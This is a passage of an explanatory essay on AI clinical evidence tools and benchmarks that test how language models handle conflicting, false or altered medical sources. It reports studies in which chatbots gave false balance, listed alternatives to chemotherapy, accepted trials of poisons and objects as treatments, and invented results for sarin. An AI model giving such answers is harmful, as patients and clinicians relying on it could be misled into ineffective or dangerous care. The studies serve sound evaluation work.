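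Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the references supported the claims attached to them. A reference can exist and still not support the sentence it follows, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested recent models on quotations from heart and diabetes guidelines.

The number of references also makes them hard to use. The answers had about 33 each, and a doctor who spent one minute on each would need more than half an hour. Suppose 2 of the 33 papers don't support the claims they follow, and the doctor opens three at random. The chance of opening at least one of the two is

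1 − (31 × 30 × 29) / (33 × 32 × 31) = 18%

so more than four times out of five the doctor would find nothing wrong.

Even a doctor who read all 33 might not learn whether the summary had weighed the evidence fairly. If six of ten trials of a drug found a benefit and four did not, an answer could cite only the six. Every reference would be real, and checking the list wouldn't reveal the four missing papers. A preference for recent papers in leading journals could make this more likely if the disappointing trials were older or appeared in smaller journals.

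### Two evaluations with opposite results

Two studies in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. One study, by researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, appeared in *Nature Medicine* and tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models performed better, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every measure.

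| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions came from | A hospital's own version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Other questions | MedQA (exam questions) and HealthBench | HealthBench |
| Physicians rating the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Each answer scored on its own | Two answers compared side by side |
| Qualities rated | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
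| Came out ahead | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

Each tool did better on questions from its own kind of user. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different questions, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Daniel Nadler, a cofounder of OpenEvidence, called the *Nature Medicine* study's use of HealthBench and MedQA intellectually dishonest because the general-purpose models might have seen the questions in training (Spichak, 2026). UpToDate objected that the sample was limited and that nobody could reproduce the results, since the researchers had released only some of the real questions. The objection about training data has some merit, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* also notes that OpenAI created HealthBench. But that objection doesn't apply in the same way to the questions from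 the hospital. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence announced in September that one of its own models had scored 100% on MedQA.

The preprint is larger and more open, since Feng and colleagues released the questions, answers and ratings. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, and matched each to physicians in the relevant specialty. The physicians did not know which systems had written the two answers in front of them. The main measure was the win difference:

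win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

A system scores 100% if raters always prefer it and 0% if it wins as often as it loses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. The physicians often rated the answers about equal. They rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7% and about equal in the remaining 40.3%.

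OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed it. None of the preprint's authors, who include Patel and Jena, the leaders of the *JAMA* study, works for the company. About half of the raters already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among those who did not, but by a smaller margin, and its lead was smaller again on questions from HealthBench. Loyal users are therefore unlikely to account for the whole result, though the 149 volunteers may differ from other doctors in ways that nobody measured.

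OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was for source quality. This is odd because raters in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. The result was similar for raters who did see the citations, but the median time for a comparison was 127 seconds. That is enough time for a physician to read two answers and rate them on five qualities, but not to look up the studies or search for ones that both answers left out.

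Neither set of physician ratings had a category for whether an answer disclosed disagreement between studies. A specialist who knew of a dispute might have marked an answer down on completeness for omitting it, but might equally have preferred the more decisive answer on clinical utility. The scores don't show which happened. In the preprint, longer answers also tended to win on completeness, so the completeness score partly reflects length.

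Exam scores are even less informative on this point. An exam question needs one agreed answer, so exam writers have a reason to avoid topics on which experts disagree. Boing Boing cites an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence got fewer than 45 out of 100 tougher medical questions right, although it had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam.

### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

A doctor could ask OpenEvidence a contested question such as, "Does graded exercise help people with ME/CFS?" ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) is a long-term illness that causes severe fatigue. Exertion can make the symptoms worse, often a day or more later, which doctors call post-exertional malaise. In graded exercise therapy, a patient starts from a level of activity they can manage and increases it in fixed steps.

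Larun and colleagues (2019) covered eight trials with 1,518 participants in the Cochrane review *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They concluded from moderate-certainty evidence that exercise probably reduces fatigue by about 3.4 points on a 33-point scale at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.3). They were uncertain whether the benefit lasts.

The evidence on harm was also uncertain. Only one trial, with 319 participants, had usable figures on serious adverse reactions. The risk ratio was 0.99, which looks like no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 6.97, so exercise could have cut the risk by 86% or multiplied it by about seven.

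Two years later the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, told doctors not to offer graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS. Its 2007 guideline had recommended the therapy for people with mild or moderate illness.

| | Cochrane review, 2019 | NICE guideline, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Probably reduces fatigue by the end of treatment | Trial evidence of low or very low quality |
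| Harm | Too little trial evidence to tell | Patients' reports of getting worse counted alongside the trials |
| What to offer | No recommendation, since Cochrane reviews do not make them | No graded exercise; an individual activity programme with specialist support for those who feel ready |

The two bodies looked at many of the same trials. They differ partly because NICE treats post-exertional malaise as essential to the diagnosis, while some trials had admitted patients without it. NICE's panel therefore marked the evidence down for indirectness. The panel also gave weight to surveys and interviews in which patients described lasting harm. Most of the trials had not recorded harms well, but patients choose whether to answer a survey, and some may have followed a programme very different from those in the trials.

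White and colleagues (2023) argued in a neurology journal that NICE had discounted trial data on harm in favour of weaker evidence and had used a new definition of the illness to downgrade the trials. Patient groups had complained that the Cochrane review was out of date and too favourable to exercise. Cochrane planned a replacement but abandoned it in December 2024.

An AI tool could answer "Yes, moderate-certainty evidence from a Cochrane review shows that exercise reduces fatigue" or "No, guidelines advise against it because it can cause harm", and cite a genuine reference in either case. A doctor would have no reason to doubt either answer. The "yes" could lead to an exercise programme that makes a patient with post-exertional malaise worse. The "no" could lead the doctor to discourage all activity, which NICE does not advise, or to assume that trials had demonstrated the harm.

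Published evaluations do not appear to record OpenEvidence's answer to this question. Both bodies accept that the trials provide little reliable evidence on serious harm, but they disagree about how far a short-term improvement in the trials applies to people with post-exertional malaise, and how much weight patients' own reports deserve. A fair answer could explain this in three sentences and add in a fourth that English guidance advises against offering the therapy. That advice concerns access as well as clinical care, since it affects what a clinic will provide.

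### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that could help with questions like this. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that it uses the GRADE system to rate the quality of medical literature while the tool answers. The ratings run from A (strong) to D (minimal).

Letter grades improve on a bare list of 33 references because a doctor can see at once whether a claim depends on strong evidence or much weaker evidence. But according to OpenEvidence's press release, the grade applies to the cited evidence, not to the answer. A well-run trial can therefore get an A even if the summary misreads it. In the miscarriage example, good research on the wrong question could get a good grade.

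Cochrane reviewers, by contrast, grade each outcome separately. In their review of exercise, they rated the evidence as moderate certainty for fatigue at the end of treatment and very low certainty for serious harm, so a single letter grade for the review would be too low for fatigue or too high for serious harm. A doctor who saw a B beside "exercise therapy reduces fatigue and is safe" would probably apply it to both claims.

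Retrieval can also affect the grade. If a search returns only the six favourable trials out of ten, the evidence looks consistent and gives no reason to lower the grade. Omitting the other four trials would then make the answer look both more positive and more certain.

No independent test of EvidenceGrade seems to have appeared yet. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by comparing its letter grades with the grades Cochrane reviewers gave the same outcomes, and by checking whether a letter grade changes when they remove the unfavourable studies. Feng and colleagues evaluated the version of OpenEvidence available on June 15, before the launch. The company has since released three new models for clinicians, so the errors and scores from earlier in the year may not describe the current product.

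### Do clinicians correct a wrong AI judgement?

Clinicians are supposed to be the safeguard against these problems. Bagla (2026) surveyed hospital doctors and found that they used AI mainly to supplement their own decisions. Common Sense Family Doctor describes a 2025 study of OpenEvidence that is consistent with this. Physicians gave high ratings to its recommendations for five patients with common conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, but the recommendations mostly reinforced the physicians' plans and seldom changed them. Five such cases are a weak basis for predicting what happens when a surgeon asks about a drug they rarely prescribe.

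Medical Economics describes an experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with planted errors. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught and corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

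Doctors may read more carefully when choosing a treatment than when answering routine messages, which people hurry through. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested a more demanding task with an older kind of AI that gave a diagnosis rather than a written summary. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3.

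Some of the clinicians also saw images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, these explanations could have shown them that it was relying on irrelevant features. Their accuracy with the biased model was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the difference from the group without explanations could be due to chance. References and evidence grades are a different kind of explanation, but this result is a reason to test whether doctors use them to reject bad answers.

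In both experiments, a careful reader could have found the mistake on the screen. But a doctor who reads that exercise reduces fatigue in ME/CFS, with a genuine Cochrane reference underneath, would realise something was missing only if they already knew about the NICE guideline.

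## HealthContradict and related tests: when one of the conflicting sources is wrong

A good answer about graded exercise for ME/CFS has to report a disagreement, because Cochrane's reviewers and NICE read many of the same trials differently. But not every answer should give two sides. If a cancer patient asks whether herbal medicine works better than chemotherapy, a search will find clinics that claim it does and cancer specialists who warn that it doesn't. Presenting these as two competing views could persuade the patient to put off a treatment that works. This false balance is the main objection to having AI tools report every disagreement they find.

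*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of the ways news writing can slant, traces false balance to journalists' well-meant effort to present both sides so that readers can form their own opinions. This approach suits questions of opinion, but on questions of fact the truth need not lie in the middle. For instance, whether concentrated 7-OH can stop someone's breathing is a question of fact, while whether shops should sell it is partly a question of values. The catalogue also cites research from 2020 suggesting that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it, so an answer could do harm just by mentioning a false claim.

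### Fifty leading questions

In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The experts paid particular attention to false balance, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group.

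Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. Ticong (2026) reports in *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* that open-ended questions produced 40 of the highly problematic answers and closed questions only 9. Ticong also quotes the paper's criticism of "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information".

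One question asked for alternatives that work better than chemotherapy. According to HT World, the chatbots usually began by warning that alternatives can be harmful and may lack scientific support. They then listed some anyway, including acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets". HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* adds that some answers pointed to clinics that sell these treatments. Asking for a list makes a chatbot more likely to produce one, even when there are no correct items to include.

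The 49.6% also includes answers that were simply inaccurate or incomplete, so it is not a rate of false balance. It is not an error rate for ordinary use either, because Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem, but Tiller argues that real users do the same, since someone who already believes in raw milk will phrase a search accordingly. The press release gives Grok 29 highly problematic answers out of 50, but the paper's statistics imply roughly 15, so 29 is probably Grok's total for both grades of problem.

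The researchers questioned the chatbots in February 2025, so the results describe models that are nearly two years old. The differences between topics may last longer than the percentages. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where people with something to sell write much of what is online. Most answers included advice to consult a professional, from 28 of 50 for ChatGPT to 44 of 50 for Gemini. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a reader work out which parts of an answer to ignore.

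By contrast, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would give false balance when a user voiced scepticism about science, and found that none did. Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus as it had before. That is safer on a settled question. But Llama was reacting to the user's attitude without any new evidence, and the same reaction on a question like graded exercise could hide a real dispute.

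### Two web pages that contradict each other

An audit of chatbots can't show why an answer went wrong, because nobody controls the chatbot's sources. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) controls them with a benchmark of 920 items. Each item has a health question, an answer that experts based on scientific evidence, and two contradictory web pages, only one of which agrees with the evidence. The items cover only 81 different questions, so each question appears with about 11 pairs of pages on average, and a model that gets one frequently repeated question wrong can lose many marks.

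The models had to answer yes or no under five conditions: from memory, with the correct page, with the incorrect page, and with both pages in each order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | From memory | Correct page only | Incorrect page only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
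| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which Meditron3-8B is based on | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would score higher than Llama and Qwen whenever they had both pages. Llama also did worse with the correct page than with no page. Both are small models, and the pages average 2,347 words.

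GPT-4o did much better. It scored higher when given two contradictory pages, in either order, than when answering from memory, so it could often identify the correct page. A tool built on such a model doesn't need to treat every contradiction as a dispute.

The order of the pages still mattered. GPT-4o scored 13.4 percentage points lower when the incorrect page came first, a net loss of about 123 of 920 items, even though the text was the same. Meditron3-8B was almost unaffected by order, and Qwen did slightly better when the incorrect page came first. In a tool that searches the web, the search ranking could set that order.

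*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) repeated the comparison with six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, and every model was less accurate with the incorrect page first. As a simple check, a developer could run each question in both orders and flag any answer that changes.

The same study tested letting the models decline to answer. It ranked questions by a score that combines a model's confidence with the output of a separate detector of conflicting evidence, and kept only the top 75%, 50% or 25%. When the incorrect page came first, accuracy on the questions kept was 3.6 to 14.4 points higher than with a ranking based on confidence alone. Declining is better than giving a wrong answer, but when the question is settled, a reader who learns only that the evidence conflicts may conclude that nobody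 knows the answer.

HealthContradict's low scores with the incorrect page may partly reflect its prompt, which told models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that followed the instruction would get the answer wrong. Still, Llama switched to a wrong answer in 58.7% of the cases it had got right from memory, compared with 31.9% for Meditron3-8B. Asked whether mobile phones cause cancer, Llama correctly answered "no" with a probability of 0.72. After reading the incorrect page, it answered "yes" with a higher probability, 0.87.

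The benchmark also labels a page "correct" only for the position it takes, so a correct page may be a poor source. For the question "Can coffee help you lose weight?", the answer is "yes", based on a meta-analysis which found that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. The correct page recommends green coffee and reads like an advertisement. The incorrect page scoffs at the idea that coffee can "magically" make people thinner. A careful reader might well trust the incorrect page more, and would then be marked wrong. Because the format allows only yes or no, the benchmark also can't show whether a model would have pointed out that the pages disagreed.

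### Trials of mustard gas and ladders

When HealthContradict gives a model both pages, at least one is right. Mo and colleagues tested what happens when all the evidence is false. They took the 203 MedEvidence questions on which Cochrane's reviewers had reached a conclusion and replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports, leaving everything else, including the numbers, unchanged. They used four kinds of replacement: invented words such as "blirbex", real medicines for other conditions, everyday objects such as bowling balls, and poisons or illegal drugs such as mustard gas. After three exclusions, 809 altered items remained.

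A model that accepted the altered trials as written would give the same answer as for the real ones. The nine models gave that answer about as often as they had with the original trials. For example, one original trial offered people treatment on the day they tested positive for HIV. The altered report said they were offered "ladder" instead, and Llama 3.1 8B concluded that ladder significantly increased the number who started treatment.

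When the evidence was about poisons, up to 80% of the outputs contained no sign of hesitation. One answer, however, included doubts about the validity of an article in which cocaine was part of an HIV treatment. Others included explanations that made the problem seem to disappear, such as that "SIM card" meant some flat, possibly absorbable material.

The models had some of the knowledge they needed, since they were more cautious about the altered treatments when they had no trials to read. But even without trials, GPT-5 mini sometimes gave wrong answers. When asked how the nerve agent sarin compared with support for self-management, it said that health improved equally with both and described results for two groups of patients who never existed.

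Mo and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations as it processed trials in which "toaster" had replaced the treatment. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's representations of medical treatments from those of ordinary objects. It classified the toaster as an object at the first mention, but as a treatment after about six mentions. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from other trials did not have this effect, so medical-sounding text alone doesn't explain it.

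Warnings helped only a little. Models told to be sceptical answered "uncertain" more often, but for every model, the rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. Asking a model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Using a second model to flag implausible evidence slightly increased uncertainty in the two small models the researchers tested, as did asking the model to answer from memory before it read the trials.

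How much of this is a fault is debatable, because the questions began "Given these studies", and someone asked what a set of studies found could reasonably report what they found. Mo and colleagues do not claim that models should reject all surprising evidence. A doctor who has never heard of blirbex should still accept good trials of it, and some poisons turn out to be medicines, as arsenic trioxide did for one kind of leukaemia. Worryingly, though, the models treated trials of bowling balls much like trials of an unfamiliar drug. A fabricated trial in real life would name a plausible drug and be far harder to spot.

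### Reversed abstracts in MedMeta

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, tested whether models could write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies. Their benchmark contains 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025, with 2,250 studies in total. Three language models compared each generated conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract.

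| Model | Memory, in steps | All the studies' abstracts | Abstracts found by search | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.17 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 2.17 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 0.98 |

The best score on true evidence was 3.17, which is moderate given that the researchers had kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions seemed to follow from the abstracts. With reversed abstracts, all seven models scored about 1. According to Ha and colleagues, the models wrote coherent but false conclusions.

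Gemini scored 2.90 from memory, only slightly below its score with all the abstracts, so it apparently knew a good deal about these topics already. It still followed the reversed evidence.

This is a harsh test, however, because every abstract supported the same wrong conclusion, so there was no disagreement between sources to notice. A pharmacist who read eleven abstracts reporting that a drug had failed would probably also conclude that it had failed. The scoring is also approximate. Ha and colleagues checked it against the ratings of nine people with medical or biological training, most with about two years' experience, and an individual score could differ from those ratings by around 1.5 points.

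BERTScore, another automatic check and a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, would have missed the problem. Gemini's conclusions scored 0.855 against the true abstracts and 0.845 against the reversed ones. "The drug reduces deaths" and "the drug does not reduce deaths" share nearly all their words. A company that tested its summaries this way could release a tool that reverses the findings of the studies it summarizes.

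### What makes a conflict real

Two sources can contradict each other without the disagreement being worth reporting. A summary has to account for how good each study is, whether the sources are independent and address the question, and when they were published.

The first two can be put into numbers. Start with the odds that a treatment works, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each source:

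odds after reading = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would report this result if the treatment works, divided by the chance that it would do so if the treatment doesn't. Suppose the odds are even at the start. A large, careful trial finds no benefit, which had a 5% chance of happening if the remedy works and a 95% chance if it doesn't, so its ratio is 1/19. Five wellness blogs praise the remedy. Such blogs would praise it 90% of the time if it worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, so each has a ratio of 1.125. The odds become

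1 × 1/19 × 1.125⁵ = 0.095

or about a 9% chance that the remedy works, although a count of sources would be five to one in its favour. If the blogs all copied the same press release, they count as one source, and the chance falls to 6%. These figures are invented, but the blogs would need to be far more discerning to make this a real dispute.

If the blogs were replaced by a second trial, as large and careful as the first, that found a clear benefit, its ratio of 19 would cancel the first trial's 1/19 and bring the odds back to even. That conflict would be real, and a summary that left out either trial would mislead readers.

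Models are unreliable on both points. Tiller complained that the chatbots gave equal weight to peer-reviewed journals, wellness blogs and Reddit. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.5 usually counted two papers from one trial as independent support.

A source can be accurate and on topic without directly answering the question. For example, a trial in which acupuncture eased nausea from chemotherapy would not be evidence that acupuncture treats cancer. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested this problem on health claims that evidence could support, contradict or leave unaddressed. They point out that a model will invent agreement if it treats any related abstract as support, and will invent a dispute if it treats missing evidence as contradiction.

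Language models that gave only a verdict scored 0.33 out of 1 with the claims alone, 0.34 with abstracts from a PubMed search, and 0.65 with reference evidence. The models could use good evidence, but the search rarely found it. When the original paper for a claim was known, it appeared in the top ten results only 22% of the time. Searching PubMed helped with claims drawn from research papers but was more likely to distract the models on broader public-health claims.

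An old source and a new one can both be right for their time, as with the July and December limits on 7-OH. But the newest source isn't always the best. *CLEAR* (2026), which proposes a method for judging medical sources against each other, notes that textbooks and hospital documents may be authoritative but go out of date, while web search results cover recent developments but vary widely in quality.

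An AI summarizer should therefore assess its sources before reporting a disagreement. It should set aside sources that don't address the question, group papers that describe the same study, and judge the quality and date of the rest. If good sources still conflict, the summary needs to say so, preferably with the likely reason. If they don't, the summary can support one side, perhaps with a sentence on where the opposing claim comes from and why it is wrong.

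GPT-4o's results suggest that models can do part of this when they are given a good source, but the tests with altered trials and reversed abstracts suggest that they do it badly when every source is wrong. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but nobody seems to have published their scores on these tests.

The rule is risky because the easiest way to weigh sources is to defer to official ones. In 2020, a tool that followed NICE on ME/CFS would have recommended graded exercise, and could have dismissed the kind of patient reports that NICE's panel took seriously a year later. A tool that discounts a source should explain why, as GRADE reviewers do, so that readers who know better can object.

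## ConflictScore and Hidden Commitment: does an answer admit that its sources disagree?

An AI answer that leaves out a conflict between good sources is hard to detect, because every sentence in it may match one of them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a score that compares each claim in an answer with each source separately. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) looks inside two small models to see which of two contradictory documents an answer came from, and tests whether one of the models would mention the conflict.

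### Why a one-sided answer can score 100%

ConflictScore extends an older method. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer into atomic facts and calculated

score = facts that the source supports / all facts in the answer

This is a form of precision, so an answer isn't penalized for leaving facts out. Min and colleagues tested the method by checking biographies against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 58%. They chose biographies because the facts are specific and seldom debatable, and because Wikipedia is reasonably consistent. The method assumes that sources don't conflict, and Min and colleagues warn that it isn't applicable where sources often disagree. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumption.

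Medical literature often breaks it. A tool then needs a rule for claims that some sources support and others don't, and one option is to accept support from any single source. *Nomad* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes research reports, uses this rule. A language model compares each claim with each cited source and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The claim counts as supported if the highest of these scores is 1:

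highest score = max(score from source 1, score from source 2, …)

A claim with one supportive paper and two unsupportive ones scores max(1, −1, −1) = 1, the same as a claim with three supportive papers. This rule is reasonable for checking citations, since a writer may cite three papers for different parts of a sentence. But it gives a claim the top score even if the other two papers found the opposite.

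### Comparing each claim with each document

ConflictScore has three steps. A language model splits the answer into claims. It then compares each claim with each document, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The last step is arithmetic and produces two numbers. The count score is the share of claims with documents on both sides:

count score = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

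The ratio score also reflects how many documents are on each side. It is the average, over all the claims, of

contradicting share = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both scores.

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a qualified answer scores better. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the search engine Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" The answer was yes, for everyone. In their example, two documents support that answer and two contradict it because some people have medical reasons to avoid a vaccine. All four support an answer that recommends vaccination in general but mentions exceptions such as severe allergies.

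### A worked example with an invented migraine tablet

Suppose someone asks about a tablet that prevents migraines, and an AI tool finds six documents. It answers: "The tablet reduces migraine days. It has no serious side effects. Insurers pay for it." The table shows how each document relates to these claims about benefit, safety and access. A dash means the document is irrelevant to the claim.

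| Invented document | Reduces migraine days | No serious side effects | Insurers pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, adults under 65 | Supports | Supports | – |
| Trial 2, adults under 65 | Supports | – | – |
| Trial 3, adults over 65 | Contradicts | Contradicts | – |
| Study of patient records | – | Contradicts | – |
| Insurer A's policy | – | – | Supports |
| Insurer B's policy | – | – | Contradicts |
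| Contradicting share | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

All three claims have documents on both sides, so the count score is 3/3 = 1, the worst possible. The ratio score is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.5. Under the older score with the any-one-source rule, the answer gets 100%, because each claim has at least one supporting document.

A qualified answer might read: "The tablet reduced migraine days in two trials of adults under 65 but not in a trial of older adults. One trial found no serious side effects, but the trial of older adults and a study of patient records found more fainting. One insurer pays for it outright, and another pays only after two other drugs have failed." If each sentence is treated as one claim, every relevant document supports at least part of it and none contradicts it, so both conflict scores are 0. The older score is again 100%, so it can't distinguish this answer from the flat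 one.

### How well it finds conflicts

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on ConflictBench, a benchmark they assembled from existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items has one claim and several documents, and the documents conflict in 1,280 of the items. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, ConflictScore found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the other items, for an F1 of 0.94. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

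Most of these items are easier than a medical dispute. Many of the conflicts come from altered passages, such as one that says Joe Biden wrote *Dreams From My Father*. In most items without a conflict, the extra documents came from unrelated questions, so a judge could easily dismiss them. By contrast, nearly all the documents returned by a search about one drug are about that drug. The closest match in ConflictBench is a set of contested questions with real web pages. On the 79 items in that set without a conflict, Gemini raised 13 false alarms and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 23.

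Liu and colleagues also read 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the answer key. Another 11 involved documents that contained both sides. One web page about whether cats understand human emotions reported that experts disagree, then concluded that cats can't read minds. ConflictScore had to give the whole page one label. The same problem would arise with a systematic review that found a benefit in younger patients and none in older ones.

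### Asking for balance

Liu and colleagues used ConflictScore to compare models. They took 100 contested questions with web pages on both sides and asked three models to write a three-paragraph report on each question's subject. They used three prompts. The plain prompt didn't mention conflict, and the balanced one told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives. The detailed one added rules, such as attributing information to its source and making definitive claims only when the documents agreed. The table shows the count scores.

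| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims had both supporting and opposing documents, whatever the prompt. With the detailed rules, GPT-5.4 mini's reports had about one fewer conflicted claim per 90 claims. Qwen3-32B did worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt. Each figure is based on only 100 reports, so differences this small could be due to chance.

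The ratio scores were much lower, between 0.14 and 0.19. GPT-5.4 mini with the plain prompt scored 0.146, so on average no more than about 28% of the relevant documents (0.146 / 0.513) contradicted a conflicted claim. The reports therefore tended to side with the majority of the documents, much as vote counting would.

The score may have missed an improvement, so this test doesn't show that prompts for balance are useless. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions lead models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which ConflictScore may split into two claims that each take a side. The same could happen to the qualified answer about the migraine tablet if the software split each sentence in half and the judge overlooked the patients' ages. The claim that the tablet reduced migraine days would then have two supporting trials and one contradicting trial, and the claim that it didn't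 would have the reverse. The two safety claims would also contradict each other, as would the two insurance claims. All six claims would be conflicted, giving a count score of 1 and a ratio score of 0.5, the same as for the flat answer.

A reader would find those two answers very different. People would have to read the reports to tell whether the prompts had improved them.

### What a good score can miss

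An answer can get a perfect ConflictScore by leaving a topic out. If the answer about the migraine tablet ended after the sentence on migraine days, both scores would still be 0, even though a patient would learn nothing about fainting or insurance. Measuring recall as SciConBench does could reveal the missing side effect, but probably not the missing insurance rule.

ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight. Suppose five good reviews find that a vaccine doesn't cause a disease, and a conspiracy website claims that it does. The accurate statement "The vaccine does not cause the disease" counts as conflicted, with a contradicting share of 1/6. The easiest way to improve the score would be to present the website's claim as another view, which is false balance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a dispute between credible sources from one that an unreliable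 source creates, and they suggest weighting documents by reliability.

The count score can miss a plain error as well. If every relevant document contradicts a claim, none supports it, so the claim doesn't count as conflicted. The ratio score does reflect the error, because the claim's contradicting share is 1. Anyone using ConflictScore should look at both numbers.

It is also slow for long answers, because the judge must compare every claim with every document. An answer with 30 claims and 33 references, about as many references as OpenEvidence typically gives, would need 990 comparisons.

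### Telling a model about its conflicts

A developer could also use ConflictScore to correct an answer before anyone reads it. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Models chose between two answers after reading ten Google results. If ConflictScore found a conflict, the model was given the details and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only prompted to watch for conflicts. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

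On the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 32 correct answers. Some of that gain may have come from having a second attempt, which the models in the comparison didn't get.

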